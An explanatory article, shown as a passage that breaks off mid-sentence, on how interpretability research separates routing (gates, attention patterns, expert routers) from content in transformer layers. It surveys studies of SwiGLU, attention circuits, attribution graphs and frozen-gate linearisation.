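# Separating routing from content in neural network interpretability

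## What gates, attention patterns and routers compute

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's weights and internal activations turn its input into its output, step by step. Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Several kinds of transformer layer multiply a signal by a number that sets whether, or how strongly, the signal's pathway through the layer is used. The number is the *routing factor* and the signal is the *content factor*.

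Interpretability researchers often study routing separately from content. They work out which earlier tokens an attention head attends to, and then what it copies from them. They ask when a neuron fires, and then how it changes the output. This practice is convenient, but not everyone in the field accepts it. How well it can work depends on the arithmetic of each layer, which differs more between layer types than the shared terms "gates" and "routing" suggest.

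### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Each layer then computes an update to the vector at each position and adds it to that vector. After any layer, the vector at a position is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the total at each position into a score for every token that might come next.

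Because the stream is a sum, an analyst can isolate the contribution of a single neuron or attention head and study what it does. Each layer rescales the stream to a standard size before using it, and in the formulas below $x$ stands for the rescaled vector. Some of the newest models no longer use a plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that widens the stream to four parallel vectors per position and mixes them around every layer with weights that depend partly on the input, so even the residual connection has routing factors.

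In each transformer block, an attention layer moves information between positions, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately.

### Neurons

An MLP layer is a bank of thousands of neurons. In the older design each neuron has an input weight vector $w$ and an output vector $w_{\text{out}}$. It takes the dot product $w \cdot x$ (the *pre-activation*), replaces it with zero if it is negative, and adds that multiple of $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. The zeroing step is the ReLU function. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, start from the observation that a ReLU neuron is already a product:

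$$\max(0,\; w \cdot x) = \mathbf{1}[w \cdot x > 0] \cdot (w \cdot x)$$

The bracketed indicator is a gate, equal to 1 when the pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise. It multiplies an ordinary linear function. The same vector $w$ determines both the gate and the linear function, and Fiat and colleagues saw no strong theoretical reason why it should. They defined a unit, the GaLU, with a separate vector $u$ for the gate: $\mathbf{1}[u \cdot x > 0] \cdot (w \cdot x)$. A small change in $u$ does not affect the output unless it flips the gate, so the gradient with respect to $u$ is zero and ordinary training cannot improve $u$. Fiat and colleagues left their gates at random starting values.

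Language models got their separate gate vectors another way, with a gate that varies smoothly and therefore trains like any other weight. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried a family of such gated MLPs. The best known is SwiGLU, whose neurons compute

$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \cdot (w_{\text{val}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The neuron then adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. The projection inside Swish is the *gate branch*; the plain linear one is the *value branch*. Names vary a good deal. Engineers speak of the gate, up and down projections, as in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024), where "up" is the value branch and "down" is the output matrix, and some researchers call the value branch the linear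 input.

A gated layer has three weight matrices and the ReLU layer had two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. On held-out text, the prediction error (log-perplexity, lower is better) fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. A *bilinear layer*, which multiplies two linear functions with no nonlinearity on the gate, reached 1.648, so multiplication alone gave most of the gain. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU.

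The Swish gate only partly resembles a softened on-off switch. For strongly negative inputs it is close to zero, as a switch would be, but for inputs just below zero it is slightly negative, with a minimum of about −0.28. For positive inputs it grows without limit, roughly in step with the input. When training DeepSeek-V4, the engineers had to cap the gate component at 10 and hold the value side between −10 and 10 to suppress outliers.

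Swish's negative stretch reverses the sign of whatever the gate multiplies. If a neuron's value branch gives −2 and its gate projection is 3, Swish gives about 2.86, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream. If the gate projection is −1 instead, Swish gives about −0.27, the activation is about +0.54, and the neuron adds the same vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied the neurons of 12 models and report clear cases where treating Swish as ReLU is misleading. They also point out that flipping the signs of both the value weights and the output vector leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged. The sign of a value branch can therefore be interpreted only together with the output vector.

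### Attention heads

An attention layer runs several heads side by side. Implementations usually stack the heads' results and multiply by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals adding up separate outputs, one per head. The output of a head at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

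with $d$ the size of the query and key vectors. The head computes a query from the current position and a key from every position up to and including it. The dot product of query and key is a score. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which makes the weights $A_{ij}$ positive and makes them sum to one. These weights are the *attention pattern*. Separately, the head computes a value vector $W_V x_j$ for each position, averages the value vectors using the pattern, and maps the average back into the residual stream with $W_O$.

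The four matrices matter only in pairs. The query and key weights together form the *QK circuit*, which determines the pattern. The value and output weights form the *OV circuit*, which determines what the head moves once the pattern is fixed.

Elhage and colleagues found an example of this division in the small models they analysed. The tokenizer stores " Ralph" with a leading space as one token, but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some attention heads partly specialised in handling such splits. When the current token is "R", the QK circuit puts weight on an earlier " Ralph", and the OV circuit raises the score of "alph" as the next token. The attention pattern alone would show that the head attends to the earlier name, but not how this affects the prediction.

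In textbook attention, the two circuits have separate weights, but some deployed models share weights between them. In the model described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), one matrix compresses $x_j$ into a short vector, and the model computes both the keys (apart from a component that encodes position) and the values from that vector. Changing the compression matrix therefore changes both which positions the head attends to and what information it moves.

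### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer takes the place of the single MLP in a block. It holds many MLPs, the *experts*, and runs only a few of them for any one token. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, wrote the layer as

$$y = \sum_i G(x)_i\, E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $G(x)_i$ is a weight from a small network, the *router*. The weight is zero for all but the top few experts, and the model skips any expert whose weight is zero. That is the whole economic point. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe a model with 47 billion parameters that uses only 13 billion for each token, because every token passes through 2 of the 8 experts in each layer.

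*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes how routing works in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each of the model's 24 layers rescales the incoming vector, multiplies it by a matrix and adds a bias to get 32 scores, one per expert. The layer keeps the four highest scores and applies softmax to them to get weights that sum to one. It then runs those four experts and adds their weighted sum to the residual stream.

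Other models vary the details, some of which affect what counts as a "routing factor". *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes a standard version that applies softmax over all the experts before selection, so the selected experts' weights sum to less than one. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) allows for softmax or sigmoid scores, with or without rescaling afterwards. DeepSeek-V3 separates the choice of expert from its weight. To balance load, it adds a bias to each expert's score when it picks the top experts, then drops the bias when it computes the weights. An expert can therefore be selected because of its bias and still contribute little. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 384 experts to choose from in each layer, of which 6 run per token, plus one shared expert that always runs. In the first three layers, a fixed hash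 of the token's identity picks the experts, so the choice is not learned.

Selection also makes the layer's output discontinuous. If two experts have nearly equal scores at the cut-off, a tiny change in the input can swap one for the other. Shazeer and colleagues called these discontinuities "theoretically scary" but had not seen them cause problems in practice.

The experts are usually SwiGLU networks, so each has a gate branch and a value branch. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of how small language models represent true and false statements, compares a layer's gate and value activations on pairs of inputs. That comparison has no meaning in a mixture-of-experts layer, because the two inputs may go to different experts, each with its own gate and value weights. The study reports this gap and offers no substitute comparison.

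### One form, and where to cut it

All four layers fit one template:

$$y = \sum_k r_k \, c_k$$

Here $r_k$ is a number, the routing factor, and $c_k$ is a vector, the content factor. For a ReLU neuron, $r$ is the 0/1 gate and $c$ is $(w \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$. For a SwiGLU neuron, $r$ is the Swish term and $c$ is $(w_{\text{val}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$. In an attention head, $k$ runs over positions, $r$ is the attention weight and $c$ is $W_O W_V x_j$. In a mixture of experts, $r$ is the router weight and $c$ is the expert's output.

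| | ReLU neuron | SwiGLU neuron | Attention head | Expert layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects among | neurons, each on its own | neurons, each on its own | positions in the text | sub-networks |
| Binary or graded | binary | graded, slightly negative to unbounded | graded, between 0 and 1 | a binary choice, then a graded weight |
| Factors sum to one | no | no | yes | in many models |
| Routing and content share weights | yes, one vector | no | no in the textbook form, partly in DeepSeek-V3 | no |
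| Content linear in the input | yes | yes | yes | no, each expert is nonlinear |

*All Routes Lead to Collapse* (Balasubramanian, 2026) defines a "content-based router" as any layer that outputs a combination of value vectors with non-negative weights, where the weights come from a similarity score between a query and a set of keys. This definition covers attention and some non-transformer architectures, but does not quite cover SwiGLU, whose gate can go negative. The template above is looser because it requires only a product.

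Because the template is loose, it does not fix where to cut between routing and content. A ReLU neuron's contribution to the stream is the product of a gate, a pre-activation and an output vector. Fiat and colleagues cut after the gate, but one can equally cut after the pre-activation, so that the whole activation $\max(0, w \cdot x)$ counts as routing and the content is a vector that does not change with the input. SwiGLU offers more choices because Swish is itself a product. The neuron's contribution is $\sigma(g)\cdot g \cdot v \cdot w_{\text{out}}$, where $g$ and $v$ are the two projections, and the usual cut falls after $g$. The output is the same wherever the cut falls, so a claim about how much the gate contributes depends partly on the choice of cut.

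Routing and content separate more naturally in attention than in MLPs or expert layers. The content that a head takes from position $j$ depends only on that position, while the weight also depends on the current position and, through the softmax, on all the competing positions. In an MLP or an expert layer, routing and content are both functions of the same vector $x$, so there is less reason to expect them to carry different information.

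### Three things called "value"

The word "value" has more than one meaning in this literature. In a gated MLP, the value branch is the linear projection that the gate multiplies, and it has one number per neuron. In attention, a value vector is $W_V x_j$, which a head computes from position $j$ before averaging across positions.

The remaining meaning comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). The paper treats an ungated MLP as a memory in which each neuron's input weights are a "key" that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is the "value" retrieved when the key matches. The formula resembles attention without the softmax, so the coefficients are non-negative but need not sum to one. This reading makes the cut after the pre-activation and treats the content as a constant. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are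 Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same reading. Below, *output vector* replaces "value" in the memory sense.

Geva and colleagues also tested whether a neuron's key is related to its output vector. For each neuron in a 16-layer model, they took the text that activated it most and compared the next word in that text with the word the output vector most favoured. The two almost never matched in the lower layers. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent, which is small but thousands of times the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. So in at least part of the network, what activates a neuron is related to what it writes.

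### Some working vocabulary

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, and a single neuron then responds to several unrelated features. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train to separate these features. Its encoder maps an activation vector to a much longer vector that is nearly all zeros, and its decoder reconstructs the original from the few nonzero entries. Ideally, each entry stands for one feature. A *transcoder* has the same structure, but it takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so it can replace the layer.

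A *circuit* is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. The terms "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" are narrower, each referring to a pair of matrices in one attention head. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies an internal activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes.

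### Three views and four questions

Researchers who accept the split between routing and content think that each factor is simple enough to understand alone, and that an analyst can combine the two accounts afterwards. Elhage and colleagues take this position on attention, describing the choice of tokens a head reads from as "completely separable" from the information it moves.

Others accept the split but think researchers should focus almost entirely on routing. They argue that with the routing factors held fixed, attention and gated MLPs do little beyond linear arithmetic, which mathematicians understand well, and that the hard part is explaining why the network selected those pathways for that input. An account that takes the selection as given leaves this unexplained.

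A third group rejects the split between routing and content, most firmly for gated MLPs. They try to explain the product of the gate and value branches as a whole, because the two train together on the same input and only their product reaches the rest of the network. In a bilinear layer, swapping the two branches doesn't change any output, so there is no fact about which one is the gate.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as an explanation, which no experiment will settle. But the views also lead to different expectations about four testable questions.

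1. How well does attribution work when gates are held constant? *Attribution* gives each component or input a score for its contribution to an output, and many methods get their scores by *freezing*: they hold every routing factor at the value it took on one input and treat it as a constant. If the split is sound, the scores should predict what happens when someone removes a component. If selection is most of the story, they should fail where removing the component would have changed the selection.
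2. Do gates and attention patterns carry content of their own? A routing factor that only opens and closes pathways should hold little usable information beyond which pathway is open. If researchers can read facts about the text from the gates alone, or steer a model by changing nothing else, then the line between the factors is less clean than the formulas make it look.
3. Can engineers train or replace one factor without the other? Joint training may adjust routing and content weights to each other (*co-adaptation*), and in that case a new gate fitted to old content should do badly.
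4. What does the choice of expert reveal in a mixture-of-experts layer? The choice is discrete and easy to record, which makes it the most convenient routing factor to study. It may show what an expert is for. It may also show a good deal about the token and very little about what the expert then does with it.

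## The case for analysing routing and content apart

In attention, routing and content act along different dimensions of the data, and the case for the split starts there. Stack the residual-stream vectors for a text into a table $x$ with one row per position. A head's output is then

$$h(x) = A\,x\,(W_O W_V)^\top$$

The attention pattern $A$ multiplies from the left and mixes rows. The matrix $W_O W_V$ multiplies from the right and changes every row in the same way, so the order of the two steps doesn't affect the result. Elhage and colleagues base their claim of complete separability on this fact, which they express with tensor products.

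In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, an analyst can write both circuits as tables over the vocabulary. The QK table contains a score for every pair of source token and current token. The OV table shows how each source token, when a head attends to it, raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare the result to a giant linear regression, in which no algorithm remains hidden but there is too much for anyone to hold in mind.

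Each table is informative on its own. Elhage and colleagues looked for heads that copy using only the eigenvalues of the OV tables. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to some weighted group of tokens raises the scores of that same group. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model copied to a significant degree. They treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not proof, since some matrices with positive eigenvalues still lower the scores of particular tokens when those tokens are attended to.

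The split also predicts mistakes. Suppose one head helps a model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK table must link "keep" to "in" and to "at", and its OV table must link "keep" to "mind" and to "bay". Neither table links "in" to "mind", so the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models. These errors are good evidence for the view, because an analyst would have expected them from the two tables alone.

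### Freezing the patterns

A head as a whole is not linear, because its attention pattern depends on the text. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining two runs of the model on the same text. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses those patterns instead of computing new ones. The next-token scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, since the model only adds vectors and multiplies them by fixed matrices.

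This holds for an attention-only model of any depth. If a second-layer head takes its values from what a first-layer head wrote, the pair behaves like one more head, with pattern $A_2A_1$ and the product of the two content matrices. Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. If the first head's output feeds the second head's queries or keys, it changes where the second head attends, which no product of two fixed matrices can describe. Freezing the attention patterns keeps the influence through values exactly but leaves out the influence through queries and keys.

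Elhage and colleagues had little success with MLPs and called the omission a major weakness. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to full language models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then run the model on the prompt, record the attention patterns and the denominators that rescale the stream before each layer, and freeze both at those values. Finally, they add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's.

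With all this in place, one feature reaches another only through additions and fixed matrices. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its effect on feature $t$ is $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $w_{s\to t}$ sums over every linear path between them. The input to feature $t$ is the plain sum of these effects:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The feature still applies its own threshold to $h_t$, and those thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left. Because the effects add up, an analyst can determine what share of a feature's input came from each source. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason for the freezing in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, and add a separate account of the attention scores, which they call QK attributions.

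Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model completing the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In their graph, each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" connects to features for writing its initial in the right place, and those features connect to the output. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, but they suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

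The error terms guarantee that the frozen model exactly reproduces the original model's activations and output on its prompt. Without the freezing and the error terms, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model gave the same next token as the original on half of a set of prompts. A better test is to change a feature in the real model and see whether the effects match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues report that the effects generally matched qualitatively, with some deviations.

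### Whole models as linear maps

Transcoders replace the MLPs with something easier to read. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, keeps the original MLPs and freezes their gates as well. The method uses the fact that each operation in many current models is a product of an input-dependent factor and a linear one. Write $x^*$ for the input under study. Golden holds the input-dependent factor at its value on $x^*$ and leaves the other free:

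| Operation | Held at its value on $x^*$ | Left free |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | the denominator | the vector in the numerator |
| SwiGLU | $\text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)$ | $W_{\text{val}}\,x$ |
| Attention | the softmax weights | the value vectors |

Every step is now a fixed matrix, so the whole model collapses into one matrix per input token. If the text has tokens $0$ to $k$, the model's final output vector is

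$$y^* = \sum_{i=0}^{k} J_i(x^*)\, x_i^*$$

Golden computes the matrices $J_i$ by automatic differentiation, the routine that computes gradients in training, while treating the frozen factors as constants. This does not change the model's weights or predictions. The method requires layers without bias terms, because a linear map must send zero to zero. Many open-weight models have no bias terms.

The sum matched the real output with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and about one in a thousand in 16-bit. Golden demonstrated this on six model families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. The error comes from rounding, and Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), the published version of the work, brings it below $10^{-13}$ in double precision.

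A matrix can map an input exactly to a model's output without explaining how the model got there. For any non-zero input $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $y x^\top / \lVert x \rVert^2$ turns $x$ into $y$. Golden's matrices are more interesting because they come from the model's own weights, and because a few directions account for most of what each one does. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading input directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the leading output directions to plausible next words such as "most" and "first".

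Golden also combined the routing of one prompt with the content of another. It took the matrices for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer of Qwen 3 8B and mixed them into the processing of "Here is a painting of the". The model went on to describe a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. So at least some of what the frozen map captures carries over to other text, though the evidence comes from a handful of prompts.

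### Why the map need not hold for a neighbouring input

The simplest gated neuron is a bilinear one with a single input and both weights equal to 1, which computes $f(x) = x \cdot x$. At $x = 3$ the gate is 3, so freezing it gives the map $3x$, which correctly outputs 9. At $x = 3.1$ the frozen map gives 9.3, but the neuron gives 9.61 because its gate has also changed to 3.1.

At $x = 3$, the frozen map gives the correct output, but its slope is 3, while the true slope is 6, half from the content and half from the gate. The ordinary derivative gives the correct slope, but multiplying it by the input gives 18, twice the true output. This is why Golden needed a special gradient. In tests on real models, the ordinary gradients did not come close to reconstructing the output.

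In a ReLU network, the gates are 0 or 1 and don't change until some pre-activation crosses zero. The frozen map is therefore correct throughout a region around the input, and the network is piecewise linear. SwiGLU gates, softmax weights and normalisation denominators, by contrast, change with any change in the input. Golden therefore calls the map for language models "pointwise" linear, and reports that the matrices become extremely different a short distance from the input, so each new text needs its own set. In the published version, computing the full set for an eight-token text on a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 10 seconds.

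Golden thinks this matters less for language than for images, because tokens are scattered points in embedding space with no real text between them. That is partly right, but an analyst usually wants to know what would have happened had one word been different, and the changed text is far from the original. Ameisen and colleagues compare their frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away. This comparison is slightly generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation gets the whole slope right at that point, while a model with frozen attention keeps only the part of the slope that runs through content.

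### The exact change in a product

How much does freezing miss? For any product there is an exact answer. Suppose an edit to the input changes a routing factor from $r$ to $r + \Delta r$ and a content factor from $c$ to $c + \Delta c$. Multiplying out the new product and subtracting the old one gives

$$(r + \Delta r)(c + \Delta c) - rc = r\,\Delta c + c\,\Delta r + \Delta r\,\Delta c$$

The content change, $r\,\Delta c$, is the effect of changing the content while keeping the old routing. The routing change, $c\,\Delta r$, is the effect of changing the routing while keeping the old content. The cross term, $\Delta r\,\Delta c$, is nonzero only when both change. For a layer with many pathways, we apply the same formula to each pathway and add the results. The formula is exact for edits of any size.

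Suppose an attention head reads two positions with weights 0.8 and 0.2. For simplicity, let their contents be single numbers, 1 and 5. An edit changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.7 and the content at the first position from 1 to 2.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output before | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Output after | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Content change | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
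| Routing change | −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Cross term | −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The output rises by 2.3. An analysis with frozen weights would predict a rise of 0.8, about a third of the actual figure. Most of the rise happens because the head's attention shifted towards the position with the larger content, which the edit had not changed. The cross term is negative because the edit increased the content at the position that lost attention.

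An experimenter can measure all of this with activation patching. Swapping in only the new content moves the output from 1.8 to 2.6, and swapping in only the new weights moves it from 1.8 to 3.8. If the two effects were additive, swapping in both would give 4.6. It gives 4.1, and the difference of −0.5 is the cross term.

The cross term shrinks faster than the content and routing changes as edits get smaller. If every change in the example were ten times smaller, the content change would be 0.08, the routing change 0.2 and the cross term −0.005. The routing change does not shrink relative to the content change, so keeping edits small does not make it safe to freeze the routing. Freezing is safe when the routing barely responds to the edit, or when the analyst has a second account of the routing.

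To defend the split, it is enough to explain $\Delta c$ from the OV circuit and $\Delta r$ from the QK circuit. The cross term follows by multiplication, so it needs no separate investigation. The two explanations don't determine how to divide credit for the cross term between the factors. Any division is a convention, and attribution rules use different ones.

### Addresses and payloads in trained models

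The algebra would hold even for a head with random weights, so it shows that an analyst can write routing and content separately, but not that the two halves of a trained head do anything understandable. Queries, keys and values all come from the same residual stream, and training could have put the same mix of information into all three. Experiments that replace one component of attention and leave the others unchanged provide evidence that this often doesn't happen.

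Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks*, trained a transformer on a task that psychologists use to study working memory. The model had only two attention layers, with two heads each, and no MLPs. It read a series of records, each specifying one of two memory registers, a symbol, and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. For each record, it had to report whether the symbol matched the one currently in that register. The model they analysed got every test item right.

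In this model, the first layer gathered each record into one position, and the second layer looked up the relevant record. Traylor and colleagues edited single words and let the edit reach only the second layer's keys, or only its queries. When they changed "store" to "ignore" in the keys of the relevant record, attention moved away from it in every case. When they changed the register in the query, the 74.1% of attention that the heads had put on the record stored in the original register shifted to the record stored in the other one. The model then gave the correct answer for the new comparison in every test case.

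Changing the current symbol in the query had no effect on attention. This may be the most informative result, because the model has to compare symbols, and a head could have searched for matching symbols directly. The trained heads searched by register instead, and the model compared the symbols after retrieval. In computer memory terms, the register is the *address* and the symbol is the *payload*.

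This clean division did not always appear. Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more models from different random starting points, and all of them scored at least 94% on the task. Five scored 100%, and three of those passed both the key and the query tests perfectly less than halfway through training. Many of the less accurate models failed the tests, scoring as low as 49% on them. These models must have solved most of the task without the division that attention makes possible.

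In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on Llama-70B, a working language model rather than a four-head model trained on one puzzle. They gave it lists of items followed by a request, such as to find the fruit. They then copied the query vectors that certain heads had computed at the end of the prompt into a second run, where the request was to find a vehicle in a different list that also contained a fruit. With the queries transplanted into 79 heads, the model picked the fruit over the other items in 86.3% of cases, while the same transplant into 79 random heads never worked.

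The queries could not have carried the answer, because the two lists had no items in common. The transplant still worked 80% of the time when the first list contained no fruit. Adding the query for fruit to the query for vehicles gave a query that worked for either 65% of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the query contains a test that the heads apply, separate from any particular item that might pass it.

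After transplanting the fruit query, they also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item in the second list, leaving the values in place. The model now chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 cases (78.3%). The heads attended to that item because it had the fruit's key, and the model named the item that was actually there. A position's key and value come from the same residual vector, so this is about as direct a test of the split as attention allows. The attention formula guarantees that swapping keys will redirect a head, but not that the model's final answer will follow.

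Sen Sharma and colleagues also blocked these heads, so that at the last token they could read only from the start of the text. Accuracy on the selection task fell from 100% to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they blocked random heads. Blocking the corresponding heads for two other tasks had much less effect, leaving accuracy at 89.8% for counting and 98.6% for checking whether an item was present. The heads found with object categories transferred well to picking out people by profession (83.6%), less well to nationality (50.4%), and poorly to words that rhyme (4.1%).

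The query transplant also stopped working when the request came before the list, because the model can then check whether each item qualifies as soon as it reads it. Sen Sharma and colleagues found evidence that the model stores the result with the item, as a flag. When they arranged for only one, wrong item to carry the flag, the model consistently chose that item, provided they also made the accompanying change at the final tokens in the early to middle layers. The last heads still have to find the flagged item, but reordering the question has moved the decision about which item qualifies out of their queries and into the vectors they read from. An account of those heads alone would miss that decision.

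### Pointers that move between layers

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) followed routing and content through several steps of a longer computation. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each fill a container, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Each experiment used 80 stories, all with questions the model answered correctly.

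According to Prakash and colleagues, the model labels the characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance. One copy of a drink's label, which means roughly "the first one" or "the second one", stays with the drink as an address. Another copy reaches the final token of the prompt and serves as a pointer. A later head uses its QK circuit to match the pointer to the address, and its OV circuit to bring back the payload, which is the drink itself. They call the whole operation a lookback.

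The test used a pair of stories. The correct answer to the first was "coffee". The second reversed the order of the characters and objects and used new drinks, and its correct answer was "tea". The vector at the final token was copied from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. Between layers 34 and 52, this made the model answer "beer", the other drink in the first story, which suggests that the vector held the answer's position in the story and not yet the drink itself. After layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector held the drink.

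The model answered "beer", which was not the right answer to either story. It would have said "tea" if the copied vector had held an answer, and "coffee" if the vector had held nothing useful. A pointer explains the result, because "the first one" refers to beer in the first story. The retrieval seems to happen between layers 52 and 56. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and preliminary signs of it on an existing benchmark of belief questions. On the benchmark, the pointer appeared at similar layers but in different directions of the residual stream, so an analyst can't assume that a pointer found with one kind of text will look the same in another.

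A second experiment tested whether pointer and address have to match. Prakash and colleagues used stories that state whether one character can see what the other does, and replaced the model's internal vectors to flip this fact. Replacing the vectors at the sentence that states the fact worked between layers 10 and 23, while replacing them at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did, as one would expect if each replacement changed one half of a matching pair and so broke the match.

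The experiments do not always separate address from payload. In an earlier step of the same computation, both sit in a single token's vector, and Prakash and colleagues replaced them together. Their result fits the lookback account, but it would also fit a model that stored the two inseparably. The key swap by Sen Sharma and colleagues is better evidence on whether the two are separable, though it comes from a different task.

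That earlier step also complicates assigning routing and content to different analysts. In it, the model uses the character and the object named in the question to look up the label of the right drink. The label is the payload of this lookup and, a few layers later, the pointer for the next one. This is Elhage and colleagues' case of one head feeding another head's queries, found in a model with 80 layers. The split holds at each head, but what one head moves as content becomes routing for another. If an analyst froze the attention patterns on the first story, the analysis would trace "coffee" directly from the word in the story to the answer and miss the role of the label that led the model to it.

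## The case that routing holds most of what needs explaining

Attribution graphs are built with attention patterns frozen, so they show what a model moved from one token to another but not why it read from the source token. Kamath and colleagues, a team that includes the developers of attribution graphs, write that this gap makes the graphs useless for many prompts.

One of their examples is Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features on the earlier token straight to the output. The edge is real, but an analyst can learn from it only that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". A head that copies names would have copied "Mary" if it had attended to "Mary". Its OV circuit is the same whichever token it attends to, so that circuit can't explain why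 the model produced this name rather than another.

More generally, attention and ReLU layers are linear once the routing is fixed, so whatever makes the model process two texts differently must lie in the routing. Kamath and colleagues claim less, presenting their method as the missing half of an account. The strong version comes from two researchers who studied ReLU networks and concluded that the gates hold almost everything a network has learned.

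### Attention scores as sums of feature pairs

Before softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is linear in the vector at the query position and linear in the vector at the key position. Suppose a sparse autoencoder writes both vectors as sums of feature directions $f_i$, with activations $a_i$ at the query position and $b_j$ at the key position. Multiplying out gives

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\,\big(f_i^\top W_{QK}\, f_j\big) \;+\; \text{terms with the bias or the reconstruction error}$$

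where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key weights. Each term measures how much one query-side feature and one key-side feature together raised or lowered the score. Kamath and colleagues call these terms *QK attributions*. The terms add up to the score exactly, so the method is only as good as the features are meaningful and the error terms small.

With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs. An analyst can read a list that long only if a few pairs dominate. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder, gives an example text where one pair is much stronger than any other. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* starts from the expectation that most pairs only add noise to the scores, and masks them out. The Haiku cases below also depend on a few kinds of pair, though Kamath and colleagues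 warn that their diagrams greatly simplify the full list.

The analyst must also know which heads to examine. For an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ in the next layer, the *head loading* is the share that head $h$ carries:

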